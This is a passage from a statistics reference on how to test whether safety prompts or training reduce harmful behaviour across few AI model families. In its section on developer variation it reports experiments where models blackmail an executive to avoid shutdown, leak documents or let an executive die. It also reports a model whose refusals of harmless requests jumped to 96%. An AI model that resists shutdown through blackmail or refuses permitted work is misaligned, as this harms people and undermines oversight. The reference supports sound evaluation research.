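Five to ten effects are rarely enough to check for symmetry before running the test. In the population of small gains and large losses, the six-family studies that give the wrong result are almost always those in which every family gained 5 points. Their data include no losses, so no diagnostic calculated from them could detect the skew. A researcher would need 14 families for a 95% chance of including at least one that loses, and 59 if only one family in 20 lost.

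Visible skew is also hard to interpret. On outside code, the nine effects have a skewness, a standard measure of lopsidedness, of 0.53. Samples of nine from a symmetric normal distribution have a skewness that typically differs from zero by about 0.59, so the nine effects are compatible with both symmetry and strong skew. The test also needs symmetry when the average effect is zero, and the true average effect behind these data may not be zero.

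Even a rare outlier can decide a result. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) added a reminder to act responsibly to the prompts of 17 models that had obeyed more than 80% of harmful instructions in a simulated hospital room. Violations fell in 15 of the models, and the average drop across all 17 was 5.5 points. They also measured how often the models refused harmless instructions. Refusals rose in nine models, fell in seven and stayed the same in one. These counts suggest no consistent effect, but the refusal rate of one small medical model, medgemma-4b-it, rose from 7.0% to 96.3%.

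That model alone adds 5.3 points to the average change. A random sample of six of the 17 models would leave it out 65% of the time. The signs are almost evenly balanced with or without it, so a test that relied on signs would not detect that the reminder had made one model useless.

### No useful test of an average without restrictions

Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved in 1956 that no useful test is valid for every population with an average effect of zero. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) states that if a one-sided test keeps its false-positive rate at or below 5% for every distribution with a finite mean, its power is at most 5% against every alternative, which a researcher could match by ignoring the data and rejecting at random one time in 20.

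*Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) gives a short proof for e-values, and the same steps work for an ordinary test:

1. Take any population of families whose average effect is a positive number μ.
2. Make a second population by replacing a small share ε of the families with ones whose effect is −(1 − ε)μ/ε. The average is now exactly zero.
3. A sample of q families contains none of the replacements with probability (1 − ε)^q. In that case it is indistinguishable from a sample from the original population, so the test rejects just as often.
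4. The test may reject in at most 5% of samples from the second population. Its power in the original population is therefore at most 0.05/(1 − ε)^q.
5. As ε shrinks towards zero, this limit falls to 0.05.

With μ = 10 points and ε = 1/1,000, the replacement families would need an effect of −9,990 points. No rate can change that much, so the impossibility result does not fully apply to harmful-behaviour rates, but power is still limited. The worst possible effect is −100 points, and replacing one family in 11 with a family that has this effect brings the average to zero when the others gain 10 points. A sample of six families includes no replacements with probability (10/11)⁶, or 56%. Any 5% test that is valid for all effects between −100 and 100 therefore has a power of at most 0.05/0.56, or 8.9%, when every family gains exactly 10 points.

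The sign-flip test would reject every time in that situation. The difference between 8.9% and 100% comes entirely from the assumption of symmetry. Without that assumption, 80% power would be possible only if six families each gained about 59 points.

### What the limits on rates can support

*A More Robust t-Test* (2020) names known bounds as one way around the impossibility result. Hoeffding published the best-known method of this kind in 1963. If independent observations must all lie between a and b, his inequality gives a 95% confidence interval for their average expected value:

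observed average ± (b − a) √( ln(2/0.05) / (2q) )

Family effects range from −100 to 100 points, so b − a is 200. With eight families, the margin is 200 × √(3.69/16), or about 96 points. An interval of plus or minus 96 excludes almost nothing, because the average must lie between −100 and 100. For the nine developers on outside code, the margin is 91 points, and the interval runs from −52 to the maximum of 100. A margin of 10 points would require 738 families.

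Hoeffding's interval is so wide partly because it uses only the average and ignores how the effects are spread out. Zhu and Duchi study tests that use all the observations and need only a lower bound. One of them is a p-value that other statisticians had proposed in 2003, and whose validity in small samples remained a conjecture until 2026. If no effect can be worse than −L, and all the observed effects x₁, …, x_q are positive, it takes a simple form:

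p = 1 / [ (1 + x₁/L) × … × (1 + x_q/L) ]

This is a one-sided p-value for the hypothesis that the average effect is zero or less. With six gains of 5 points and a worst possible loss of 20, each factor is 1.25, so the p-value is 1/1.25⁶, or 0.26. Six gains in a row have exactly this probability in the population with four gains of 5 for every loss of 20. The sign-flip test gives the same six gains a one-sided p-value of 0.016.

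On outside code, the nine effects give a p-value of 0.067 with a lower bound of −100. The high starting rates justify a tighter bound, because a family that is already unsafe in more than 80% of cases cannot get worse by more than 20 points. If the population of interest contains only such families, the lower bound is −20 (L = 20) and the p-value falls to about 0.0003. The evidence that the reminder helps these families on average therefore does not depend on symmetry, though it does require the nine developers' effects to behave like independent draws from that population.

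## Whether model families are independent of one another

All the methods described so far, including those that don't assume symmetry, require the family effects to be independent. Symmetry does not guarantee independence, because each effect can be symmetric about zero while the effects rise and fall together. In that case, six positive effects are much weaker evidence than six heads in six independent coin tosses.

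### How correlation raises the false-positive rate

Suppose an intervention has no effect on average, and each family's effect is the sum of a part common to all the families and a part of its own:

Xⱼ = A + Bⱼ

Here A, B₁, …, B_q are independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variances. Half the variance of each effect comes from A, so any two effects have a correlation of one half. The probability that all q effects are positive takes four steps:

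1. Xⱼ is positive exactly when A is greater than −Bⱼ.
2. All q effects are therefore positive exactly when A is the largest of the q + 1 numbers A, −B₁, …, −B_q.
3. These q + 1 numbers are independent draws from the same distribution, because a normal distribution with mean zero is symmetric. Each is equally likely to be the largest.
4. The probability that all q effects are positive is therefore 1/(q + 1).

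All q effects are negative as often as they are all positive, so they share the same sign with probability 2/(q + 1). With six families, this happens 29% of the time, compared with 3% if the effects were independent. With ten families, it happens 18% of the time instead of 0.2%.

With six families, a two-sided 5% test rejects exactly when all the signs agree, so its false-positive rate is 29%. With ten, a result can be significant even if some families disagree, so the rate is well above 18%. The next table includes weaker correlations. Its ten-family figures are for the ordinary t-test, which behaves much like the sign-flip test when ten effects are normally distributed. (These and the other error rates and p-values in this section are calculations for this reference.)

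| Correlation between effects | Six families | Ten families (t-test) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 11.0% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 28.6% | 51% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 doubles the error rate with six families. In the skewed population of small gains and large losses, adding families reduced the error rate, but here it makes matters worse. If each effect has variance s² and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

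s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/q)

As q grows, this approaches ρs² rather than zero. The test compares the average with the spread between the effects, and a shift that moves every family equally changes the average but not the spread. No diagnostic calculated from the effects can therefore distinguish an accidental shift of 10 points in all six families from a real average effect of 10 points.

### Where the dependence comes from

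Some sources of dependence make the true effects similar. Others give every family the same measurement error.

| Source | What it correlates | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared base weights | True effects | Merging the models into one cluster |
| Distillation from another lab's model | True effects | Merging, if the researcher knows about it |
| Common training data | True effects | Limiting the claim to models trained on similar data |
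| One judge model for every family | Errors | Hiding the condition from the judge, and checking its labels against human ones |
| The same prompts for every family | Errors | More prompts, or a separate sample for each family |

Whether a common ancestor and shared errors both matter depends on the null hypothesis. Both matter under the population null. Under the fixed-family null, the true effects are fixed numbers, so only the shared errors matter.

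Common training data causes dependence between model families only if the tested families share something that other families in the population lack. If every family in the population learned from the same web pages and therefore responds to a reminder in the same way, that response is the population average, which the researcher wants to estimate. Dependence may therefore be a problem for a claim about models trained on different data in three years' time even if it isn't for a claim about today's models.

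Shared prompts are harmless under the null hypothesis that the reminder has no effect on any prompt. An unlucky selection of prompts then cannot create an apparent effect, and the remaining noise comes from each model's own answers. Shared prompts are a problem when the reminder helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

A shared judge can be a bigger problem, because adding prompts does not remove its errors. Suppose a reminder leads agents to add a warning before they run the malicious code anyway, and the judge wrongly marks 5% of runs as safe because of the warning. Every family then shows a false improvement of about 5 points, and six families give a p-value of 0.031. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Gemini-2.5-Pro judged every run, including those of Gemini-3-Pro, another Google model. Constant leniency towards Gemini-3-Pro cannot explain the results, since that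 model had the highest unsafe rate of the ten without the reminder and the lowest with it. A judging error triggered by the reminder would be harder to rule out.

Studies of safety interventions usually measure how often models comply with harmful requests, and estimates of this rate can differ widely between judge models. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models with two judges, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen. The judges' estimates of how often each model refused harmless requests had a correlation of 0.990, but their estimates of how often each model complied with harmful ones had a correlation of only 0.356. For Llama-3.1-8B, one judge's estimate of the harmful compliance rate was 0.11% and the other's was 1.12%.

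### How often models make the same mistakes

Adding a second judge helps less than it would if the judges were independent, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set, where random choice would give 33%. On the second set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more, by 2 points on the first set and 7 on the second, after adjustment for accuracy and other features. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even if they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and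 colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Later studies convert such correlations into an effective number of independent models by dividing the number of models by Kish's design effect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models classifying software were equivalent to 1.6 independent ones.

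It is less clear how much of this dependence comes from models belonging to the same family. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between families, and the 21 judges were equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. Kohli found a difference of only 0.05 between the within-family and between-family correlations. The three most correlated pairs were all of models from different families, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation (0.60). Keeping only one judge per family reduced the effective number of independent judges to 1.9. The gap may be larger in *SynthAVE* partly because some pairs of judges were the same model with different prompts.

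Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, conclude that the number of providers or families is a poor guide to whether models will fail together. They propose a more direct measure, based on how well a compression program can shorten two models' responses when it processes them together. Across 38 models, pairs that were more different by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmark families, though the association was modest. A researcher who can test only six model families could use a measure like this to avoid choosing near-duplicates.

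These correlations describe which questions models get wrong, so they do not apply directly to family effects. A family's effect is its failure rate without the intervention minus its rate with it, and this subtraction removes much of what the models have in common. If two models fail on the same 90 tasks out of 100, with and without a reminder, their errors have a correlation of 1 but both effects are zero. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, but this figure does not measure whether an added instruction would help them equally.

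The relevant correlation is between families' responses to interventions. One experiment cannot measure this correlation because it gives only one effect per family. A researcher would have to test the same families with many interventions and see whether they respond alike. Until someone does, the evidence on shared errors is a good reason to doubt independence but gives no value for ρ.

### Shared weights and distillation

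Shared weights are the easiest kind of relationship to check. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test based on the fact that the order of the hidden units in a neural network is arbitrary. Unit 12 in one model has no special resemblance to unit 12 in another that started from separate random weights, but the units still match if one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other. The test shuffles the units of one model many times and compares the real match with the shuffled ones, so it is itself a permutation test. Among 210 pairs of models with the same architecture, it identified all 69 related pairs, including one in which a model had been trained on 750 billion further tokens. A second version works across architectures but does not give an exact p-value.

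This method needs the models' weights, which are not public for six of the ten models in the reminder experiment. It also counts two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if they were trained on the same data or one was trained on the other's answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives exact tests that use the order of the training data, which normally only the developer knows. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) needs only the models' outputs. It checks whether two models produce the same next token more often than supposedly unrelated control models do. If the controls were trained on the same sources as the two models, the comparison cannot detect what they all share.

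Models that start from the same weights can still behave quite differently, evidently largely because of their later training. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-32B by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, the DeepSeek model complied with 15.7% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, while Alibaba's own chat version complied with none.

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, can connect developers that share no weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested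 outputs from OpenAI's models. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, described in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output in training.

Anthropic, Moonshot and MiniMax are three of the nine developers in the reminder experiment. If Moonshot and MiniMax distilled Claude, as Anthropic alleges, the three developers' models may not be independent. But the alleged campaigns mostly targeted coding, reasoning and tool use, and Anthropic thinks distilled models are unlikely to keep its safeguards. On outside code, the reminder reduced unsafe runs by 83 points for Anthropic, 17 for MiniMax and 1 for Moonshot, which shows no sign of a shared response. Anthropic says DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. That could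 pass on Claude's judgement of what a good answer is, and perhaps its attitude to risk.

### Model, family or developer

A researcher can count models, families or developers as independent units, and the choice can change the conclusion. For tool reuse, the one-sided p-value is 0.055 with nine developers. Counting ByteDance's two models separately makes ten units and lowers the p-value to 12/256, or 0.047, just below the 5% level.

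This lower p-value comes from splitting ByteDance's average effect of 4 points into 0 for Doubao and 8 for Seed-OSS, not from additional evidence. The zero contributes nothing to the test, and replacing a 4 with an 8 reduces the number of combinations that total 12 or less from 14 to 12.

The unit of analysis should depend on the claim. A company that wants to know whether a reminder will work in another developer's model should count developers, because models from one developer share staff, data and training methods. If the question is whether the reminder will work in future models from the same nine companies, it also matters how much models from the same company vary, and testing one model per company can't show that.

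That variation can be very large. An experiment published in 2026 tested 22 models from nine developers in simulated workplaces, where an agent could blackmail an executive to prevent its own shutdown. One condition added an instruction not to jeopardise human safety. The researchers ran each model 100 times per condition. Four of the models came from DeepSeek:

| Model | Blackmail without instruction (%) | Blackmail with instruction (%) | Effect (points) |
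|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 72 | 74 | −2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94 | 73 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 64 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95 | 10 | 85 |

Each effect has a sampling error of 4 to 6 points, which is too small to explain these differences. The effects have a standard deviation of 37 points, slightly more than the 33 points across nine developers in the outside-code experiment. A study with one model per developer could have found an effect of −2 or 85 points for DeepSeek, depending on which model it used. The effect also depends on the task. In V4 Pro, the same instruction reduced leaks of confidential documents from 54% to 12%, and the rate at which the model let an executive die from 91% to between 10% and 13%.

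Al Hasan and Biswas report that refusal and compliance are more stable within model families than between them, and suggest that one model represents its family's safety profile reasonably well. Their formal comparison covers only three generations each of Llama and Qwen, and neither result was significant (p = 0.07 for refusals of harmless requests and 0.14 for harmful compliance). The evidence of stability is strong for Qwen, with refusal rates of 3.2%, 2.7% and 3.3%. Llama's rates varied more, at 6.6%, 17.1% and 8.6%, and the larger Llama-3.3-70B, which was not part of that comparison, refused only 2.0%.

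Both findings can hold, because the audit measured levels of behaviour and the blackmail experiment measured how much the instruction changed behaviour. The three newest DeepSeek models blackmailed in 94%, 95% and 99% of runs without the instruction, but their rates ranged from 10% to 73% with it. A family's usual behaviour may therefore persist from one model to the next even when its response to an intervention varies widely.

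Effects can also differ between models because their starting rates differ. In the same blackmail experiment, the safety instruction reduced GPT-4.1's rate from 91% to 9%. GPT-5.5 did not blackmail in any condition, so the instruction had nothing to reduce. Averaging the two effects, 82 and 0 percentage points, would give OpenAI an effect of 41 points, which describes neither model. A study that treats developers as its independent units should therefore still report each model's effect.

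None of this proves that models from one developer are independent. Four models are too few to show how strongly effects cluster by developer, and their effects could vary widely even if they share a common shift. For claims about other developers, counting developers rather than models is still safer because it doesn't depend on how strongly effects cluster.

### Merging related clusters

Researchers who suspect that some families are related usually average those families' effects and treat the result as one cluster. The test then flips their signs together, so the effects can depend on each other in any way that leaves their average symmetric. Lau notes that the sign-flip test remains valid however a researcher combines clusters that were independent to begin with. Merging too many families therefore reduces power but does not raise the false positive rate, as merging too few can.

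If ten models form five related pairs, treating each pair as one cluster reduces the number of clusters from ten to five, and no two-sided result can be significant at 5%. The next table shows how some groupings would affect the reminder experiment. The third row treats Anthropic, Moonshot and MiniMax as one cluster because of the alleged distillation.

| Grouping | Clusters | Two-sided p, outside code | Two-sided p, tool reuse |
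|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 10 | 0.004 | 0.094 |
| Developers | 9 | 0.004 | 0.109 |
| Developers, with three merged | 7 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| American and Chinese developers | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For tool reuse, merging three developers lowers the p-value from 0.109 to 0.031. Moonshot's effect of −12 was the only negative one. Averaging it with the other two developers' effects, 0 and 4, gives −2.7, which is the smallest of the seven effects in magnitude, so the p-value can still be low despite the negative sign. Merging also changes the question slightly, because each of the three developers now has a third of the weight of each unmerged developer. The lower p-value would be valid only if the researcher had fixed the grouping in advance, using information about how the developers made the models.

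Alternatively, a rule can choose the clusters from the data. Cai (2022), in *Panel Data with Unknown Clusters*, developed one for units that researchers observe over many time periods:

1. Estimate the correlation between the errors of every pair of units over time.
2. Treat any correlation smaller than T^(η − ½) as zero, where T is the number of periods and η is a value between 0 and ½ that the researcher chooses.
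3. Put units that are still linked into the same cluster, including those linked only through other units.
4. Run the sign-flip test on the resulting clusters.

Cai proves that this procedure recovers the true clusters with probability approaching 1 as T grows, if real correlations are not too close to zero. The proof requires a large T but allows for a small number of units.

For model families, prompts could take the place of time periods. Correlations across prompts would show which families respond to the reminder on the same prompts, but not a shift that is equal on every prompt, because that shift is part of the average effect and drops out of the errors. Detecting such a shift would require many interventions on the same families.

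Even 25 interventions would be too few for a reliable grouping. With η = 0.1, the threshold would be a correlation of 0.28, and about six or seven of the 36 pairs among nine unrelated developers would exceed it by chance. Since one link joins two clusters, most of the nine could end up in the same cluster. A higher threshold would avoid these false links but miss real correlations below it.

Real correlations may be too widespread for merging to help. In Kohli's study, every pair of judges had an error correlation of at least 0.16, measured on 1,000 items. With η = 0.1, the threshold for 1,000 items is 0.06. If family effects were as correlated as those errors, Cai's rule would merge all nine models into one cluster, and the two-sided p-value would always be 1.

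## When whole developers have the intervention and others do not

A sign-flip test needs an estimated effect for each model family, which a researcher usually cannot get when the intervention is a training method or a company policy. Each developer contributes a single harmful-behaviour rate, so there is no effect whose sign the test could flip. The evidence is the difference in rates between the developers that have adopted the intervention (the adopters) and those that have not.

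A permutation test judges that difference by relabelling the developers:

1. Compute one harmful-behaviour rate for each developer.
2. Subtract the adopters' average rate from the non-adopters' average rate.
3. List every way of choosing the same number of adopters from all the developers, and compute the difference for each choice.
4. The one-sided p-value is the share of choices that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

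Suppose three adopters have rates of 12%, 18% and 25%, and three non-adopters have rates of 22%, 31% and 40%. There are 20 ways to choose three developers from six. The adopters' rates add up to 55, and only one other set of three (12, 18 and 22) has a sum that low, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. To reach 1/20, every adopter must have a lower rate than every non-adopter. (The p-values and error rates for invented examples in this section are calculations for this reference.)

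| Adopters | Non-adopters | Possible choices | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 5 | 252 | 0.004 |
| 1 | q − 1 | q | 1/q |

When the two groups are the same size, swapping them reverses the sign of the difference, so the two-sided p-value is twice the one-sided one. Three developers against three can never give a two-sided p-value below 0.10. With a single adopter, even a one-sided p-value of 0.05 requires 20 developers in total.

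The list of possible choices of adopters has to include the actual one. MacKinnon and Webb (2020), in *Randomization Inference for Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters*, describe a common formula that leaves it out. With three adopters among six developers, that formula uses only the other 19 choices and can give a p-value of zero. They note that including the actual choice never makes the test less conservative.

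### What random assignment guarantees

Suppose a regulator draws lots to decide which three of six developers must adopt a measure first. If the measure changes nothing, each developer's rate is the same whichever three are drawn. All 20 possible draws are equally likely, so the test is exact for the no-effect null, however much the developers differ. As *Inference with few treated units* points out, this works even with a single treated unit.

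The guarantee does not cover the hypothesis that the average effect is zero. Suppose five developers have an unsafe rate of 24%, the sixth has a rate of 0%, and the measure would bring any developer that adopts it to 20%. Five developers would improve by 4 points and the sixth would get worse by 20, so the average effect is zero. In half of all draws, the sixth developer is among the adopters. The three adopters then have rates of 20%, the three non-adopters have rates of 24%, and the p-value is 0.05. The test therefore finds a benefit half the time, even though the regulator assigned the measure at random.

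A lottery among so few developers also tends to produce unbalanced groups. If three of the six are large companies and three are small, three adopters cannot include equal numbers of each. The test is valid over all possible draws, but it may reject too often in some of them, such as those where most adopters are large. One remedy in *Inference with few treated units* is to count only the draws with the same imbalance as the actual one. With two large adopters and one small one, nine draws remain, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.11. If all three adopters are large, only the actual draw remains, so the p-value is always 1.

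### When developers choose for themselves

Developers usually decide for themselves whether to adopt a safety measure, so the permutation test has to assume that their rates would be exchangeable if the measure did nothing. This assumption can fail because the adopters' rates would have been lower anyway, or because their rates are more or less variable than those of other developers.

Cautious companies are probably more likely to adopt safety measures, and their models may be safer for many other reasons. Suppose rates of unsafe behavior are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, and adopters' rates would average one standard deviation lower even without the measure. A one-sided 5% test would then wrongly indicate that a useless measure works in 26% of studies with three developers on each side. With five on each side, this rises to roughly 40%, because a larger sample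 makes it easier to detect a difference that the measure did not cause.

A difference in variability is harder to notice. Suppose a measure does nothing and the expected rate is 20% for every developer. Three adopters follow the same industry standard, so their rates are within a fraction of a point of 20%. The three non-adopters each follow different practices, so their rates are scattered widely and symmetrically around 20%. Whenever all three non-adopters are clearly above 20%, the p-value is 1/20. That happens with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, so the false-positive rate of a one-sided 5% test is 12.5%.

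With four or five developers in each group, the rate in this example falls to 6.25%. The problem can be much worse when the groups are unequal in size. If one of 20 developers has the intervention, and its rate has twice the standard deviation of the others', it has the lowest rate in 19% of studies instead of 5%.

MacKinnon and Webb report the same problem in policy studies where the treated groups have more or fewer people than the untreated ones. Averages for small groups are noisier, so the test rejects too often when the treated groups are small and too rarely when they are large. A researcher testing AI models can avoid this source of unequal noise by testing every developer on the same number of prompts, but that does not remove differences in how consistently the developers work.

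### Tests for a few unequal clusters

An ordinary t-test that allows for unequal variances can solve this only if each group has enough developers to estimate its variance. In a simulation from *Inference with few treated units* with 100 untreated units and no treatment effect, a nominal 5% test rejected 15% of the time with five treated units, 35% with two and 84% with one. MacKinnon and Webb explain that this happens because the regression fits the treated units' average exactly, so those units' residuals must add up to zero. With a single treated cluster, this removes nearly all the information about how variable the cluster is, and the standard error is often too small by a factor of five or more.

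A different approach is to keep the permutation test but demand a smaller p-value. Hagemann (2019), in *Permutation Inference with a Finite Number of Heterogeneous Clusters*, assumes that the cluster estimates are independent and normally distributed, with the same mean under the null hypothesis, but lets their variances differ in any way. The most extreme result is the one in which every treated cluster is above every untreated one, or below it in a test for a reduction. If the smaller group has a clusters and the larger has b, the probability of that result is at most

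1/2^a + 1/2^(b+1) − 1/2^(a+b)

For three clusters against three, this is 17%. Hagemann's numerical calculations suggest that the true maximum is 1/2^a, or 12.5%, as in the example above. So with three developers in each group, the result is not significant at the 10% level even if the two groups separate completely, if their variances could be very different. A one-sided 10% test requires at least four clusters in each group, a one-sided 5% test at least five, and a two-sided 5% test at least six.

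The next table shows how small the ordinary permutation test's p-value must be for the adjusted test to reject at a one-sided level of 5%.

| Clusters in each group | Required p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0158 |
| 6 | 0.0227 |
| 8 | 0.0306 |
| 10 | 0.0420 |
| 12 | 0.0491 |

The adjustment nearly disappears with 12 clusters in each group, but it remains severe when the groups are unequal. With five clusters in one group and 12 in the other, the required p-value is 0.0073, which is lower than with five in each.

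In simulations with six treated and six untreated clusters, Hagemann made between one and six of them 100 times as variable as the rest. The adjusted permutation test's false-positive rate stayed between 2.3% and 4.6%. A t-test by Rustam Ibragimov and Ulrich Müller was also valid, but its false-positive rate fell as low as 0.02%, which left it with little power in some settings. With one noisy cluster and a real effect of 2.5 times the other clusters' standard deviation, the permutation test detected the effect 50% of the time and the t-test 7%. When all six untreated clusters were noisy, the t-test did slightly better, though neither test had much power.

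*Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (Hagemann, 2017) has a test for even smaller numbers of clusters. The test assigns a pretend treatment to every possible set of clusters and corrects the resulting differences for unequal variances. In simulations with three treated and three untreated clusters, it was more powerful than the sign-flip test on paired clusters and the Ibragimov–Müller test. With six of each, all three tests gave similar results. But the placebo test's theory requires either a growing number of clusters or very similar clusters, and six AI developers may not meet either condition.

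Hagemann also reanalysed an experiment in which Joshua Angrist and Victor Lavy offered low-achieving pupils in Israel cash rewards for doing well in the Bagrut, the exams required for university. The choice of statistical test made a large difference. Hagemann used data on 2,948 girls who had been fairly close to passing, from 32 schools, 15 of which were in the reward programme. A regression on all the girls together gave an increase of 11.4 percentage points in the chance of passing, with a standard error of 3.7, which is significant at any conventional level.

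Hagemann then ran a separate regression for each school, which reduced the data to 32 numbers, and compared the 15 treated schools with the 17 untreated ones. The estimated effect was slightly larger, at 13.2 points, but the adjusted permutation test was significant only at the 10% level, narrowly missing 5%. The standard error of 3.7 points is valid only if the regression accounts for everything the girls in a school have in common. If it doesn't, the evidence for the rewards is much weaker than the first analysis suggests. An AI study with 15 adopters and 17 non-adopters would be unusually large.

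### A single adopter

When only one developer has adopted a measure, that developer's rate gives no information about how much it might have varied. *Inference with few treated units* describes methods that estimate this variation from the untreated units, which requires assuming that the treated unit is similar to them. Lau and Li (2025), in *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test*, express this assumption as a number, ρ, the largest ratio the researcher will allow between the treated cluster's standard deviation and that of any untreated cluster.

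Their test statistic, t, is the difference between the treated cluster's estimate and the average of the m untreated ones, divided by the standard deviation of the untreated estimates. The result is significant if

|t| > t* × √(ρ² + 1/m)

where t* is the usual critical value from Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The square root is there because the treated cluster contributes ρ² to the variance of the difference and the average of the others contributes 1/m. Lau and Li prove that, at conventional levels and with at least five or so untreated clusters, the worst case is the one in which all the untreated clusters are equally variable and the treated one is exactly ρ times as variable.

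A researcher who does not want to choose ρ can solve for the largest value at which the result is still significant:

ρ = √( (t/t*)² − 1/m )

Suppose nine non-adopters have an average unsafe rate of 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the only adopter has a rate of 25%. Then t is 3.5, t* is 2.31 for a two-sided 5% test, and ρ is 1.48. The result is significant unless the adopter's rate is more than about 1.5 times as variable as the most consistent non-adopter's. A permutation test on the same ten developers could not give a p-value below 0.10. Lau and Li's test can give a smaller one because it assumes that the rates are normally distributed, but nine non-adopters are too few to check that assumption.

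Lau and Li apply their test to a 1911 New York law that required a permit to carry a concealable weapon. The original study compared New York with nine other states, and its bootstrap p-value for the fall in gun suicides was zero. In Lau and Li's test, the fall is significant at the 5% level only for ρ up to 1.03, so it is no longer significant if New York's rate was even slightly more variable than that of the steadiest comparison state. But New York had 9.2 million people and the largest comparison state had 3.4 million, so New York's rate may well have been steadier than the other states' rates.

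The ratio ρ accounts only for differences in variability. If the one adopter is an unusually cautious company whose models would have been safer anyway, a large ρ does not prevent that difference from being mistaken for an effect of the intervention.

### Three medical families

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models that differ in a training choice made by their developers. It tested whether 22 models followed Japanese medical ethics in 2,345 three-turn conversations designed to gradually elicit harmful answers. Six of the models had extra training for medical use. Two judge models scored each answer from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest), and a model passed a conversation if all three answers scored above 2. Most commercial models passed more than 85% of the conversations, while the medical models passed between 14% and 36%.

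The six medical models come from only three families, MedGemma, HuatuoGPT-o1 and II-Medical, with two sizes of each. The 16 general models come from seven developers. If an analyst treats each model as a separate unit, there are 74,613 ways to choose six from 22, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is about 0.00001. Comparing three medical families with seven general developers leaves only 120 ways to choose three from ten, which raises the smallest p-value to 0.008. Even this count overstates how many independent groups there are, because Google made both MedGemma and Gemini, and II-Medical started from Alibaba's Qwen3. The p-value below 0.001 that Liu and colleagues highlight is for the decline in safety scores from one turn to the next, not for the difference between medical and general models.

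The two groups are also not exchangeable. In all five model series that Liu and colleagues examined, larger models were safer. The medical models are small or medium-sized, while many of the general ones are the main products of the richest AI companies. Most of the safety gap could exist even if medical training had no effect.

Liu and colleagues therefore also compared II-Medical with the Qwen3 models from which its developer had trained it. The average safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion-parameter one. This is much better evidence that the medical training reduced safety, since size and original training are the same within each pair. Sampling noise cannot explain the drops, because even the smaller one is at least eight standard errors, treating the conversations as independent (calculated for this reference).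 But both pairs involve the same two developers and amount to one cluster, so they provide little evidence about what medical training does at other companies.

### Pairing similar developers

Few adopters have a counterpart as close as Qwen3 is to II-Medical. But a researcher can pair each adopter with a non-adopter of similar size and capability, and subtract the adopter's rate from the non-adopter's. Each pair gives one effect, and the researcher can apply the sign-flip test to those effects.

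Pairing solves the problem of unequal variances. If the measure does nothing and both rates in a pair are symmetric about the same value, their difference is symmetric about zero, even if one rate varies far more than the other. In the example with adopters close to 20% and scattered non-adopters, all five pairs would favour the measure in 1/32 of studies, which equals the test's one-sided p-value. If a coin toss decides which developer in each pair adopts the measure, the differences are symmetric under the no-effect null without any assumption about the developers, as in Fisher's argument about maize plants.

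Pairing developers halves the number of units, which raises the smallest p-value the test can produce. With six developers, the smallest one-sided p-value is 0.125 for the paired test and 0.05 for the unpaired permutation test. With ten developers, the values are 0.031 and 0.004. A two-sided paired test needs at least 12 developers to reach significance at the 5% level.

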